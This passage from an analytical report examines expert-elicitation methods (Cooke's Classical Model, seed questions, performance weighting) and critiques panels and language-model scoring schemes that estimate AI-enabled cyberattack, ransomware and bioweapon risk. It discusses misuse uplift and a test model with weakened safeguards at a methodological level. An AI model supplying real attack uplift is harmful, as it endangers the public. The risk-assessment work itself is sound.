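The most common number of seeds is ten, but Hanea and Nane show that with so few the statistic is still far from following the chi-squared curve. They also describe two imaginary experts who give identical answers except for four medians. The expert whose four medians are exactly right scores 0.39, while the other scores 0.83. This happens because the model counts an exact hit as falling in the lower of the two middle bins. Hanea and Nane give little meaning to differences above 0.05, which they treat as a rough line between acceptable and poor calibration, and they advise against drawing conclusions from a gap like this one. However, the weights are proportional to the scores, so the expert with the worse medians would get about twice the weight if their information scores were equal.

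Ten seed questions also expose ranges that are too narrow much better than ranges that are too wide. An expert whose 90% ranges contain all ten true answers, with five on each side of the median, still gets a calibration score of 0.55. Only the information score penalizes this expert for wide ranges. Cooke originally recommended eight to ten seeds. Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15 for a workshop of a day or more with up to 35 other questions, though they say this is based on experience rather than research.

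### The track record

*Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) collected 33 professional studies from 2006 to March 2015, with panels of 4 to 21 experts and 7 to 17 seed questions. *Expert Elicitation* (Colson and Cooke, 2018) reports that fewer than a third of these experts were statistically accurate. By 2020 the collection had grown to 49 studies and 530 experts. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) found that about three-quarters of them scored below 0.05 for statistical accuracy. If all of them had been well calibrated, only about one in twenty would have scored that low.

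A weighted combination of experts also has quantiles, so analysts can score it on the seed questions like an individual expert. Colson and Cooke compared combinations by the product of accuracy and information. Weights based on the seed questions, called performance weights, beat equal weights in all but one of the 33 studies, and the typical product was 3.4 times as high. This result is *in-sample*, because the analysts chose the weights to do well on the same questions they used for the comparison.

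For a fairer test, Colson and Cooke calculated the weights from 80% of the seeds and scored the combination on the other 20%, repeating this for every possible split. With ten seeds, there are 45 splits. Performance weights still did better in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen with a probability of about 0.001 if the two methods were equally good. But the advantage shrank from a factor of 3.4 to 1.44. In the larger collection, performance weights did better in 42 of 49 studies, by a typical factor of 1.63.

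The advantage of performance weights over equal weights comes entirely from narrower ranges. On the seed questions set aside for testing, Cooke and colleagues found an average statistical accuracy of 0.43 for performance weights and 0.54 for equal weights, but performance weights had a high enough information score to more than make up for the difference. They consider this a good trade, since a perfectly calibrated expert would average 0.5 and doubling the information score roughly halves the width of a 90% range. Someone planning for a catastrophe might disagree, because if the main worry is that the true value is far above everyone's best guess, a wide range that is slightly more likely to contain it is more useful than a narrow one.

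### Objections and replies

How performance weights compare with equal weights depends on how researchers set seed questions aside for testing. In 2008 Robert Clemen removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights from the rest and tested them on the question he had removed. Performance weights outperformed equal weights in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be due to chance. Lin and Cheng repeated this with more studies and found a significant advantage for performance weights in a set of 28 studies but no significant advantage in a set of 40.

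Cooke replies that removing one seed at a time is biased against performance weights, and illustrates this with a coin. One expert says the chance of heads is 80%, and another says 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, each expert deserves half the weight, and the combined forecast is 50%. If one of the tails is removed, the first expert fits the remaining tosses better and gets four-fifths of the weight, so the combined chance of tails falls to 32%. The test then scores that forecast on the removed tail. Removing a head lowers the combined chance of heads to 32% in the same way, so the combination does worse than it should every time. The bias is real, although two experts with exactly opposite views are an extreme case.

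Colson and Cooke's choice to calculate weights from 80% of the seeds is also open to question. Performance weights had a statistically significant lead when at least half of the seeds were used to calculate them, but not when 20% to 40% were. Colson and Cooke argue that weights based on so few seeds are too erratic to resemble those a real study would use. That is reasonable, but with ten seeds, using 80% leaves only two for testing the weights.

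Even with more seeds, the weights can depend heavily on which ones are used. A 2018 study of ice sheets had 20 experts and 16 seeds. When Cooke and colleagues calculated the weights from every possible set of 13 seeds, eight experts received some weight at least once, and seven of those eight received anywhere from none of the weight to all of it, depending on which three seeds were left out. They conclude that such tests support the method in general but can't validate the weights in any particular study.

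Bolger and Rowe (2015), in *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment*, questioned whether it is worth weighting experts unequally. Cooke objected, in a reply also titled *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment* (2015), that their evaluation did not use the public data on how experts had performed. Bolger and Rowe answered that only experiments could settle the matter. The public data come from studies whose organisers chose the experts and seed questions to suit each client, and Cooke has co-written much of the research that supports his method. However, anyone can download the data and check the results.

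Cooke and colleagues used 570 seed questions from the 49 studies to test another objection, that equal weights are already good enough for a central estimate and performance weights mainly improve the ranges. Their benchmark, the simple average of the experts' medians, had a typical error 1.65 times that of the median of the performance-weighted distribution and 1.46 times that of the median of the equal-weight distribution. They describe these as improvements of 65% and 46%, which correspond to reductions in error of about 39% and 32%.

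Most of the gain comes from combining whole distributions instead of averaging medians, and unequal weights add little. Weighting experts by performance reduces the typical error of the combined distribution by only about 12% compared with equal weights, and this may overstate the benefit because the weights came from the same questions as the errors. In one seed question, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The true number was 200. The average of the experts' medians was 533, because a few very high answers pulled it up, while the medians of both combined distributions were close to 200. Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, adds that extreme errors seem to be so common among experts that averaging more people's best guesses may not bring the average any closer to a stable value.

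The case for performance weights also requires the differences between experts to be more than luck. To test this, Cooke and colleagues created 1,000 artificial versions of each panel by randomly redistributing the members' answers to each question among them. If the members differed only by luck, the real panel's average accuracy should have exceeded that of 95% of its shuffled versions in two or three of the 49 studies. It did so in 20. They estimate that luck may be enough to explain the differences in about a fifth of the panels. In the others, some experts are consistently better than others at judging their own uncertainty, at least within one set of seed questions.

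Cooke writes in the magazine *Resources* that experts' forecasting skill doesn't correlate with their citations or status, which matches what the reef study found. Hemming and colleagues applied the Classical Model to the reef study's answers and concluded that performance weights can improve a panel's estimates but don't always do so. They think the main benefit of seed questions is that they give analysts evidence for choosing how to combine the answers, even if that evidence favours equal weights.

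### Possible seeds for AI misuse

Hanea and Nane prefer seed questions about the same subject as the target questions to ones about a neighbouring subject. They also prefer predictions to questions about the past, since an expert may remember a past result, and want seed questions to have exactly the same format as the target questions. In two studies they cite, experts who were good at giving quantiles tended to be worse at judging how quantities depend on one another.

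The Classical Model in its usual form needs answers that are quantities, which rules out some obvious yes-or-no questions, such as "Will an AI-assisted attack shut down a power grid in 2027?" There is a version for yes-or-no events, but it requires many more seed questions, and analysts have rarely used it. Organisers would do better to ask for rates and counts in both the seed and target questions. The table lists four candidates.

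| Possible seed | Risk factor it bears on | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Results of an uplift trial that its authors have not yet published | Chance of success | Trials are few, and experts may have heard the result |
| Scores of the next models on a named benchmark | Chance of success, indirectly | The scores tend to rise or fall together |
| Next year's count of reported frauds or attacks of a given type | Number of actors and attempts | The count depends on reporting habits |
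| Share of newly disclosed software flaws that attackers exploit within a year | Attempts and chance of success | It covers only cybercrime |

Seed questions about unpublished trials come closest to the question of how much a model helps people. A single trial can supply several, such as the success rate in each group, the time people took and the share who gave up. Researchers have scored forecasts against the result of one laboratory trial. The organisers need the trial team's cooperation and have to leave out anyone who worked on the trial, which in a small field may exclude some of the best-informed people.

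Benchmark scores are plentiful and arrive within months, but they aren't independent. If the next model is much better than an expert expected, it will probably exceed the expert's median on every benchmark. An expert whose 90% ranges contain all ten scores, with all ten above the median, gets a statistical accuracy of only 0.001, because the test treats one mistake as ten. Cooke and Goossens report a similar result from a study of how radioactive particles settle on the ground, in which 13 of the 14 true answers were above the medians of the equal-weight combination, which scored 0.001. For a study of Dutch dikes in which many measurements tested the same few judgements, they counted 47 seeds as ten. Organisers who use benchmarks could do the same, or take one score from each of several unrelated fields.

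Incident counts can make poor seed questions because experts may know the general trend but not what moves the yearly figure. Cooke and Goossens describe a case in which experts estimated how many pieces of space debris had entered orbit in particular years. The experts assumed steady growth, but the actual numbers fluctuated, so their answers revealed little about their expertise. A count of AI-related fraud could fluctuate just as much when a police force changes its reporting form. Confidential figures from banks or insurers may be steadier, and experts cannot look them up.

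Exploitation rates are more clearly defined, and a panel on cybercrime could get new answers each year. As a partial precedent, Cooke and Goossens list a panel of 13 information-security experts who answered ten seed questions. Both ways of combining the experts' judgments were well calibrated, scoring 0.71 with performance weights and 0.80 with equal weights, and performance weights gave noticeably narrower ranges.

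Whichever seed questions they use, organisers should also compare the panel's forecasts with those of a simple rule, such as assuming that the recent trend will continue into next year. In one of the Delft studies, traders predicted the next day's opening level of the Amsterdam stock exchange. Their combined forecast had an excellent statistical accuracy of 0.95 but was no better than a prediction from historical averages.

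### Would the skill carry over?

Performance weighting relies on people who do well on the seeds also doing well on the target questions. Researchers can rarely check this, because the targets usually cannot be observed. In an exception described by Cooke and Goossens, five staff of a property investment firm predicted 16 published rent indices, which served as seeds, and the rents of 15 of the firm's own buildings. The actual rents were available a year later. Over all 31 questions, the performance-weighted combination had a statistical accuracy of 0.82, compared with 0.005 for equal weights, although the equal-weight medians were slightly closer to the truth. This is encouraging, but it was one small panel, and the targets were very similar to the seeds.

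Experts' performance on seed questions is less certain to carry over to the target questions when the two differ more. Cooke and Goossens cite research in which scores on general-knowledge questions did not predict how well experts did in their own field. In the dike study, the seeds came from water levels about two metres above normal, while the targets concerned levels above three and a half metres, where a dike might fail. The weights were useful only if experts who understood ordinary high water also understood extreme floods. The difference would be larger for AI misuse, where the seeds would come from common frauds and minor intrusions and the targets would be attacks that may never have happened.

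A panel that gives ranges that are too narrow on seed questions will probably do the same on the target questions, since this tendency seems to be stable within a panel. Knowledge of what current models can do should also help the panel estimate the chance of success, at least for steps that resemble those in the seed questions. Knowledge of attackers is more specific to the type of attacker. A panel that predicts fraud counts well has shown that it understands a large population of people who want money. People who might want to cause mass deaths have different motives, may respond differently to a new tool, and are too few for their numbers to follow a steady trend.

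Past panels on deliberate violence give some reason for caution. *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2019), an earlier draft of their paper, lists the subjects of all 49 studies. The top-ranked expert in the terrorism panel had a statistical accuracy of only 0.02, and the best expert in the political violence panel was among the weakest of the best experts across the 49 studies. The top-ranked expert in a bioterrorism panel scored 0.31, but that panel's questions were about how the human body responds to a dose, not what attackers would do. Three panels are too few to show that human intentions are harder to estimate than biology. Even in the terrorism panel, performance weights beat equal weights by a factor of 1.3 on the seed questions that were set aside.

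Seed questions are weakest as a test of very small probabilities. The Classical Model checks only how often the true answer falls below an expert's 5% quantile or above their 95% quantile. Suppose an expert names a level of damage that they expect to be exceeded once in 1,000 cases, but it is actually exceeded once in 100. With ten seed questions, there is about a 90% chance that no case exceeds that level, so the mistake would usually go unnoticed. Organisers would need hundreds of seed questions to find it, which is more than any panel will answer.

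Cooke and Goossens leave it to whoever commissioned the study to judge whether an expert who was confident and wrong on the seed questions should have as much influence on the target questions as one who did well. If no seed questions are relevant enough to decide this, they advise analysts to drop performance weights and either survey the range of expert opinion or give each interested group an equal say. In a model of AI misuse, the best choice of weights can differ between risk factors. Performance weights are easiest to defend for success rates and for attempts at common crimes. Equal weights, with every individual estimate shown, are safer for the number of people who would attempt a catastrophe, because no available seed question is similar enough to that one.

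## What expert panels have estimated about AI misuse

Four recent panels have estimated harms from AI. Two made estimates for the parts of a cyberattack, one estimated the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic, and one estimated the chance of catastrophe in 24 areas of AI risk. None of the organisers report scoring panel members on seed questions, so readers can check the estimates mainly by looking at how the questions were asked and whether the answers are consistent with each other.

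### One step of a cyberattack

SaferAI ran the smallest of the panels as a pilot. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked cybersecurity experts about a criminal group that attacks a large American company. The group tricks an employee with a targeted email, installs malware, spreads through the network, and then steals data or demands a ransom. The experts estimated only the chance that the group develops and deploys working malware, assuming that the email has worked and that the group can use the AI model's full capabilities. The organisers told them that professional forecasters in a separate study had put this chance at 25% without AI.

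To specify how capable the model was, the organisers used Cybench, a benchmark of 40 puzzles from hacking competitions. Each puzzle has a first solve time, the time the fastest human team took to solve it. The organisers chose five puzzles with first solve times from seven minutes to five and a half hours. For each one, the experts had to assume it was the hardest puzzle the model could solve. They had seven and a half minutes to read about the puzzle and make an estimate, five minutes to discuss it and two and a half minutes to revise.

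Murray and colleagues report that the models of early 2025 would raise the group's chance of success from 25% to between 30% and 35%, a risk ratio of 1.2 to 1.4. A model that could solve the whole benchmark would raise it to between 40% and 65%, a risk ratio of 1.6 to 2.6.

These numbers come from very few people. Of the 20 experts invited, nine attended the two-hour online workshop, and two of those left halfway through. The organisers then dropped two of the remaining seven because later conversations confirmed that they had misread the question. That left estimates from only five people, in two separate discussion groups, for the three hardest puzzles. The table shows averages of the individual final estimates that Murray and colleagues published.

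| First solve time of the hardest puzzle the model can solve | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28% | 27% | 28% |
| 42 minutes | 42% | 28% | 36% |
| 2 hours 3 minutes | 39% | 30% | 35% |
| 4 hours 4 minutes | 58% | 33% | 48% |
| 5 hours 30 minutes | 72% | 38% | 58% |

For the hardest puzzle, the three people in Group A answered 70%, 70% and 75%, and the two in Group B both answered 38%. The average of all five answers, 58%, is about 12 points from the nearest one.

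The groups disagreed about what the puzzles measure. Group A reasoned that many criminal groups have limited skills, so a model that can solve hard technical problems would help them a lot. Group B thought the puzzles were too self-contained, because real malware work involves many connected problems. They also thought few criminals know how to get good results from a model. More puzzle scores would not settle this, because both groups already accepted that the model could solve the puzzles. Murray and colleagues recommend tests that are closer to the real activity, such as uplift trials.

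The discussions may have caused some of the gap between the groups. One member of Group B lowered their estimate for the easiest puzzle from 75% to 30% after hearing the others. Another wrote that the discussion had persuaded them to think less about how hard a puzzle was and more about whether it resembled a real network. With only two groups, nobody can tell whether the groups' views differed from the start or diverged because members persuaded one another.

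The supplied baseline and the order of the puzzles may also have affected the answers. Group B's first estimates included 25.1% and 25.5%, which look like tiny adjustments to the 25% baseline. The organisers always presented the puzzles from easiest to hardest, and some participants said this inclined them to raise their estimate each time. The order could therefore explain part of the rise from 28% to 58%. The organisers could have tested this by shuffling the puzzles for some experts. The experts also made different assumptions about whether the model could solve a puzzle every time or only occasionally, and they asked how well defended the company was and how long the criminals had.

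### A whole ransomware attack

SaferAI's next panel had more time and estimated a whole attack. For *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine models of different cyberattacks. Human experts estimated the effect of AI in one of them, and language models supplied the estimates for the other eight. In the attack the experts considered, a criminal group locks up the data of a small or medium-sized business and demands a ransom. The organisers approached 43 experts, and nine took part. They followed the IDEA protocol, with superforecasters leading the discussion between the two rounds.

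Each expert had to estimate the model's ten risk factors at five levels of AI capability, giving a range and reasons for each of the 50 estimates. Six factors were probabilities of succeeding at a step, such as getting into the network. The other four were quantities: the number of criminal groups, how often each group attacks, the ransom and the victim's recovery costs.

The experts disagreed much more about the quantities than about the probabilities. Disagreement about quantities also grew as the imagined AI became more capable, while disagreement about probabilities stayed about the same. Murray and colleagues point out that this could simply be because a probability can't exceed 100%. For example, the baseline chance of getting into the network was 60%, so an expert's estimate could be at most two-thirds higher, whereas an estimate of the number of criminal groups could be ten times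 the baseline.

In discussion, the experts also explained why they disagreed about ransomware. Some argued that a lack of technical skill isn't what keeps people out of the business. Newcomers usually join an established operation, and one of these, LockBit, asked for a deposit of one bitcoin. Victims also need to believe a threat before they pay, which gives known groups an advantage. Others expected new groups to start up on their own with old ransomware code, especially in countries with weak law enforcement. The experts also disagreed about the number of attacks. Some thought AI could do most of the slow technical work, while others doubted that criminals would want to attack more often, since that would attract the police.

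These business decisions have a large effect on the total, but computer security experts may have little special insight into them. Suppose one expert thinks AI would raise the number of groups by 10%, the attacks per group by 20% and the damage per attack by 10%. Another thinks it would double the number of groups, triple the attacks per group and raise the damage per attack by 50%. Even if they agree on the chance of success, the first expects yearly harm to grow by about 45% and the second expects it to grow ninefold. When Murray and colleagues combined the real panel's estimates in a simulation, the average increase in risk was above the 75th percentile of the results, because a minority of very high values pulled it up.

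A few answers are hard to interpret. One expert's estimate of the risk with AI was a third of the baseline without AI. Murray and colleagues suspect that the expert ignored the baseline. The expert may instead have thought the baseline was far too high, in which case comparing the two numbers would wrongly make it look as if the expert believed AI cuts the risk by two-thirds. Organisers can avoid this problem by asking each expert for their own baseline. Another expert gave the same answer for all five levels of AI capability on one factor, perhaps through carelessness or perhaps from a considered view that AI makes no difference to that factor.

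Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were further from the group's average. The correlations for individual experts ran from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38, so some experts were about as sure of themselves when they were far from the average as when they were close to it. This test doesn't measure accuracy, and an expert who rightly gave a narrow range far from the average, knowing a fact that the others had missed, would score poorly on it. Seed questions would have compared the experts' answers with known facts.

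The ransomware estimates assume that criminals have full access to the AI and that defenders do not improve their methods in response. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers to make decisions.

### The yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. They answered between December 2024 and February 2025, according to an article on Wish Pittsburgh. Participants estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people, then estimated it again for 13 scenarios in which language models had reached some level of ability by early 2026. The term "human-caused" could cover accidents as well as attacks, so the estimates are not purely about misuse.

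The median expert put the chance at 0.3% a year. This rose to 1.5% if a model could match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about problems that come up in laboratory work. Since the epidemic would kill at least 100,000 people, the increase of 1.2 percentage points represents at least 1,200 expected deaths a year. The superforecasters gave similar answers. In an earlier tournament, by contrast, superforecasters generally gave lower chances of biological catastrophe than biorisk experts did, as Williams reports in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*

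The two numbers can be checked against each other. A person's overall forecast should be the average of their forecasts with and without the new ability, weighted by how likely they think the ability is. If *q* is the probability that models reach it by early 2026, and *r* is the yearly risk if they don't, then:

0.3% = *q* × 1.5% + (1 − *q*) × *r*

Because *r* can't be negative, *q* can be at most 20%. The panel's answers pass this check, since most participants did not expect a model to match the virologists until after 2030. If *q* were 5%, for example, *r* would be about 0.24%. The check is only rough, because a group's medians may not satisfy the equation even when every member's answers do.

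By April 2025, a few months after the survey, the institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio had found that OpenAI's o3 model already matched the top team. This suggests that the panel's estimate is now 1.5%, but there is reason to doubt this. Someone who expected this result in the 2030s would see it in 2026 as a sign that AI in general was advancing much faster than they had thought. Part of the increase to 1.5% probably reflects that wider surprise rather than the danger of this one ability. The experts gave increases of a similar size for several of the other abilities, which supports this explanation.

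The experts also misjudged how hard the test would be for a model, so they may have misjudged what passing it would mean for a real attempt. But the 0.3% is out of date too, because it came from people who mostly assumed that models would not have this ability for years. The panel's answers support a figure above 0.3% but don't show how far above. In a later survey, most forecasters slightly lowered their risk estimates after seeing the results of a laboratory trial, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

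The experts also estimated how much safeguards would lower the risk. If AI enabled half of non-experts to complete a difficult laboratory task, the median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25%, up from the original 0.3%. Suppose, in addition, that AI companies kept their leading models private and protected them against attempts to get past the safeguards, and that the law required companies selling synthetic genetic material to screen their customers and orders. The estimate then fell to 0.4%, which removes about nine-tenths of the increase. The experts were told to assume that these measures were in place, so the 0.4% doesn't include the chance that governments never adopt them. Models that anyone can download already exist, and keeping the leading ones private would require new rules.

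### Catastrophe in 24 areas of risk

The largest panel had 272 experts from 37 countries. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) recruited them for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a Delphi study with three rounds between September and November 2025. The study divided AI risk into 24 domains, only three of which are specifically about malicious use. The others include discrimination, environmental harm and weak regulation. Experts rated the domains they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

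For each domain, an expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or something comparable, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide. The experts answered once assuming that nobody would add new safeguards against AI risks, and once assuming that governments and organisations would take practical, cost-effective measures.

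Without new safeguards, the experts' average estimate of the probability of catastrophe was at least 10% in 18 of the 24 domains. It was highest for "dangerous capabilities", at 21.5%, followed by "weapons and cyberattacks", at 21.0%. With practical measures, both fell to about 12%, but all 24 domains stayed above 5%. In the paper, Saeri and colleagues explain that the figures summarise what the experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies. The study's public summary, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, says that 18 domains "carry" a probability of at least 10%, which makes the estimates sound like measurements.

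Saeri and colleagues warn against combining the 18 figures to conclude that catastrophe is almost certain, because they did not ask about the domains jointly and the outcomes are probably correlated. If each domain had a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2030 and all were independent, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. The table shows how much correlation could change this result, assuming that the domains fall into equal groups, that all the domains in a group reach catastrophe together or not at all, and that the groups are independent.

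| How the 18 domains are related | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
|---|---|
| All independent | 85% |
| Six groups of three | 47% |
| Three groups of six | 27% |
| One group of 18 | 10% |

The domains overlap. If AI helped someone build a biological weapon, the attack would belong under both "weapons and cyberattacks" and "dangerous capabilities", as Saeri and colleagues acknowledge. Two other domains, competition between developers and the failure of governance, are mostly reasons why a disaster might happen, so an expert on either could count the same attack again. The 85% is therefore not a sensible estimate of what the panel believed.

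But overlap can't explain the high figures for individual domains. The chance of at least one catastrophe can't be lower than the chance in the most dangerous domain, so even with complete overlap it would be 21.5% within five years. The expected number of domains that reach catastrophe is the sum of their probabilities, however closely the domains are related. That sum is about 2.5, using the published figures for the five most severe domains, 10% for another 13 and 5% for the last six. Even if a typical catastrophe counted in five domains at once, the panel's estimates would imply about one catastrophe every ten years.

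### Why the figures may be so high

The definition of a catastrophe explains part of it. A loss of $100 billion is about a thousandth of the world's annual output, yet the description for this level on the scale is "economic collapse". Experts who focused on the dollar figure and those who focused on the description were judging very different events. If cybercrime costs $500 billion a year, as Anterola and colleagues assume, AI would only have to increase it by 4% to add $100 billion over five years. An expert who added up losses in this way could reasonably have answered well above 21%. The scale also has no level for losses between $10 billion and $100 billion, so anyone who expected a loss of $50 billion had to choose a level that was too high or too low.

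The answer format may also have raised the numbers, if it led experts to spread their points more evenly over the five levels. An even split would put 20 points on catastrophe, which is close to the averages for the two most dangerous domains. The experts didn't simply split their points evenly, since the average severity in these domains was 3.49 out of 5 and an even split would give 3. But a weak tendency towards an even split is enough to distort a small probability. Someone who believes the chance of catastrophe is 1% but moves 40% of the way towards an even split will put 8.6 points on it.

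The figures are means, so a minority of very high answers may also have pulled them up. Saeri and colleagues report that their experts differed sharply on how many points to give to catastrophe. One expert on discrimination described putting 70% on substantial harm and 30% on severe harm, which leaves nothing for catastrophe. The published 95% interval for weapons and cyberattacks, from 15.1% to 27.5%, shows how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts, not how much individual experts disagreed.

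The sample may be biased towards concern. Some experts nominated themselves, and all rated their own specialities, which they may consider more dangerous than other people do. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge both problems. They chose specialists because generalist forecasters lack the knowledge to compare 24 technical risks, but accept that specialists may be less well calibrated.

Nobody has measured how much each of these explanations contributes. Organisers could find out by randomly assigning some experts to a simpler question, such as the chance that an AI-enabled attack kills more than a million people by 2030, and letting them write any number. If their answers were far below 21%, the threshold and the format would probably explain the difference.

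### Comparing the panels

The Delphi study and the epidemic survey both covered biological attacks, but the Delphi estimate is much higher. A 21% chance over five years is about 4.6% a year if the risk is constant, which is about three times the epidemic survey's higher estimate and 15 times its lower one, even though the Delphi study's death threshold is ten times higher. However, the Delphi category also includes cyberattacks and every other kind of weapon, and financial losses alone can meet its threshold. The Delphi figure is also a mean, while the epidemic survey's is a median. The two results therefore don't contradict each other, but the Delphi figure is unsuitable for estimating the risk of a biological attack.

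Saeri and colleagues defend their estimates on the grounds that these are within an order of magnitude of those on forecasting platforms. This is a loose standard, since 21% is within a factor of ten of 2.1%. They also mention forecasting tournaments with much lower estimates, from 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, but at least one of those tournaments defined a catastrophe as about 800 million deaths.

The panels also differ on how much safeguards would help. Experts in the Delphi study estimated that unspecified practical measures would cut the risk from weapons and cyberattacks by a little over 40%, while those in the epidemic survey estimated that a set of named measures would cut the risk by 68%. The second estimate is easier to use because a government can tell whether it has adopted the named measures. Saeri and colleagues kept their description short to avoid anchoring the experts, and they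 acknowledge that different experts may have imagined different policies.

The epidemic survey's question about when a model would match the virologists is the closest any of these studies came to a seed question. The answer was known within months, and most participants had predicted too late a date. One question is not enough to justify weighting participants' estimates, but the institute could check whether those who expected the result early also gave different estimates of the risk. SaferAI could have added a similar test by asking its experts to predict when models would solve each of the puzzles. By autumn 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was solving 55% of the 37 Cybench puzzles that its developer tested, so many of those predictions could already be scored.

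## Estimates made by language models

SaferAI needed thousands of estimates for its nine models of cyberattacks, far more than a human panel could supply. Researchers have therefore begun to use language models to make estimates. Some studies have a language model score a single harmful request or answer, while others have it play a panel of experts and estimate the risk factors one by one.

### Rating how hard a request is to carry out

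Chen and colleagues estimated how likely harmful requests were to be carried out from how difficult that would be, treating easier requests as more likely. They had gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, rate each request's difficulty for a bad actor from 1 to 5. Copying a phishing template is a 1 because it takes only basic internet skills. Setting up a phishing website is a 2, and building custom malware from existing tools is a 3. Projects that need world-class experts and vast resources are a 5.

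The model saw only the request, although execution likelihood is supposed to depend on the response. Vague and detailed responses to the same request therefore get the same label, regardless of how much each one helped.

Chen and colleagues compared the model's labels with 115 that people had assigned. The model chose the same level 68% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. Coming within one level is fairly easy, since a labeller that always answered 2 would do so for every request that people rated 1, 2 or 3. GPT-4o Mini, a weaker model, matched the human label only 42% of the time but came within one level 92% of the time.

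Chen and colleagues labelled the unsafe requests in two large public collections of real chatbot conversations and found average costs of 1.35 and 1.13. The averages in four widely used safety benchmarks ranged from 1.5 to 2.1, which suggests that benchmarks overrepresent requests few people could act on, compared with ordinary use. However, people planning a serious crime may avoid services that publish users' conversations, and a rare request can account for much of the expected harm if the harm it enables is severe enough.

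The labels only rank requests. To calculate expected harm, an analyst has to assign a number to each level, and the numbers chosen can reverse the ranking. In the table, request A has severity 2 and cost 1, and request B has severity 4 and cost 3.

| How the analyst converts the labels | Expected harm of A | Expected harm of B |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood falls evenly from 1 at cost 1 to 0.2 at cost 5; severity stays as it is | 2 | 2.4 |
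| Each extra level of cost divides likelihood by 10; severity stays as it is | 2 | 0.04 |
| Each extra level of cost divides likelihood by 10; each extra level of severity multiplies harm by 100 | 100 | 10,000 |

The labels don't show which row is right. Cost also doesn't account for whether anyone wants to commit the act. Sending a threatening message costs almost nothing, yet most people who could send one never do. To turn the labels into probabilities, researchers would need to know how many of the people who received answers at each level went on to cause harm.

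### Multiplying the steps of an attack

Kim and Potluri (2025), in *Monte Carlo Expected Threat (MOCET) Scoring*, go further and calculate expected casualties. They take a model's instructions for making a weapon and split them into steps. For each step, a program finds the 20 most similar questions in existing test sets. The share of those questions that the model answered correctly becomes the step's chance of success. Then:

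casualties per attempt = chance of step 1 × chance of step 2 × … × average casualties in past attacks

casualties per year = casualties per attempt × attempts per year

Kim and Potluri tried this on a small open model with weakened safeguards, using one biological and one chemical weapon. The biological instructions had a 1.18% chance of success, and past attacks averaged about 50 casualties, which gives 0.58 casualties per attempt. The chemical instructions had a 0.82% chance, and past attacks averaged 2,315 casualties, which gives about 19 per attempt. They used 30 attempts a year, their count of mass murders in the United States in 2017, and got 17.5 casualties a year for the biological weapon and 568 for the chemical one.

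Using the figure of 30 in both totals means assuming that every mass murderer would have tried to make both weapons with the model's help. If only one in a thousand would try, the 568 falls to about 0.6. The paper's own history of attacks suggests that 30 is much too high. It lists five major attacks with the chemical weapon since 1975, or about one a decade. Thirty attempts a year with a 0.82% chance of success would produce about one every four years in the United States alone.

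Two annotators with PhD-level training also judged the instructions. They gave the chemical ones a 0.5% chance, close to the calculated figure, but gave the biological ones 16.5%, 14 times the calculated figure. With the annotators' figures, the yearly totals would be about 245 casualties for the biological weapon and 347 for the chemical one, so the chemical weapon would look 1.4 times as dangerous instead of 32 times. Kim and Potluri regard the comparison as indirect support for their method. It is hard to see why, although nobody tried the instructions, so the annotators could be the ones who were wrong.

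The test questions measure whether a model's information is correct, but a novice can fail at a step even with perfect instructions. Kim and Potluri acknowledge that they assume correct information is enough, which raises their estimate. They also assume that the user can't check facts or ask the model again, which lowers it. They checked the step estimates, which were higher on average for questions the model got right than for those it got wrong. The estimates therefore contain some information, but the check doesn't show that steps rated at 80% work 80% of the time.

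Kim and Potluri also state that errors of about 10% in the step chances change the final score by only about 1%. Their derivation replaces each step's chance with the average across all steps. Deviations from an average cancel out by definition, leaving only a small remainder. Errors in actual estimates may not cancel, as the table shows for 20 steps.

| Errors in the step chances | Calculated chance of success, relative to the true one |
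|---|---|
| Ten steps 10% too high, ten steps 10% too low | 0.90 |
| All 20 steps 10% too high | 6.7 |
| All 20 steps 10% too low | 0.12 |

Over 20 steps, a shared error of 10% in each estimate inflates the result more than sixfold or cuts it to about an eighth. Even when the errors largely cancel, the small remainders add up and leave the result off by about 10%. Shared errors are likely here because every step's estimate comes from the same model, the same test questions and the same matching rule. If answering a question about a step is generally easier than doing it, all the estimates will be too high.

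The score also depends on the number of steps. If each step has an 80% chance of success, instructions with 20 steps score 1.2%, but a more detailed answer that splits the same procedure into 40 steps scores 0.013%. Smaller steps should be easier, but their estimates may not be higher, because the program matches steps to questions by meaning. A more helpful answer could therefore look safer. Kim and Potluri describe their scores as order-of-magnitude estimates and argue that the scores are still reliable for comparing safety measures. That would be true only if the compared answers had similar numbers of steps.

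### SaferAI's simulated experts

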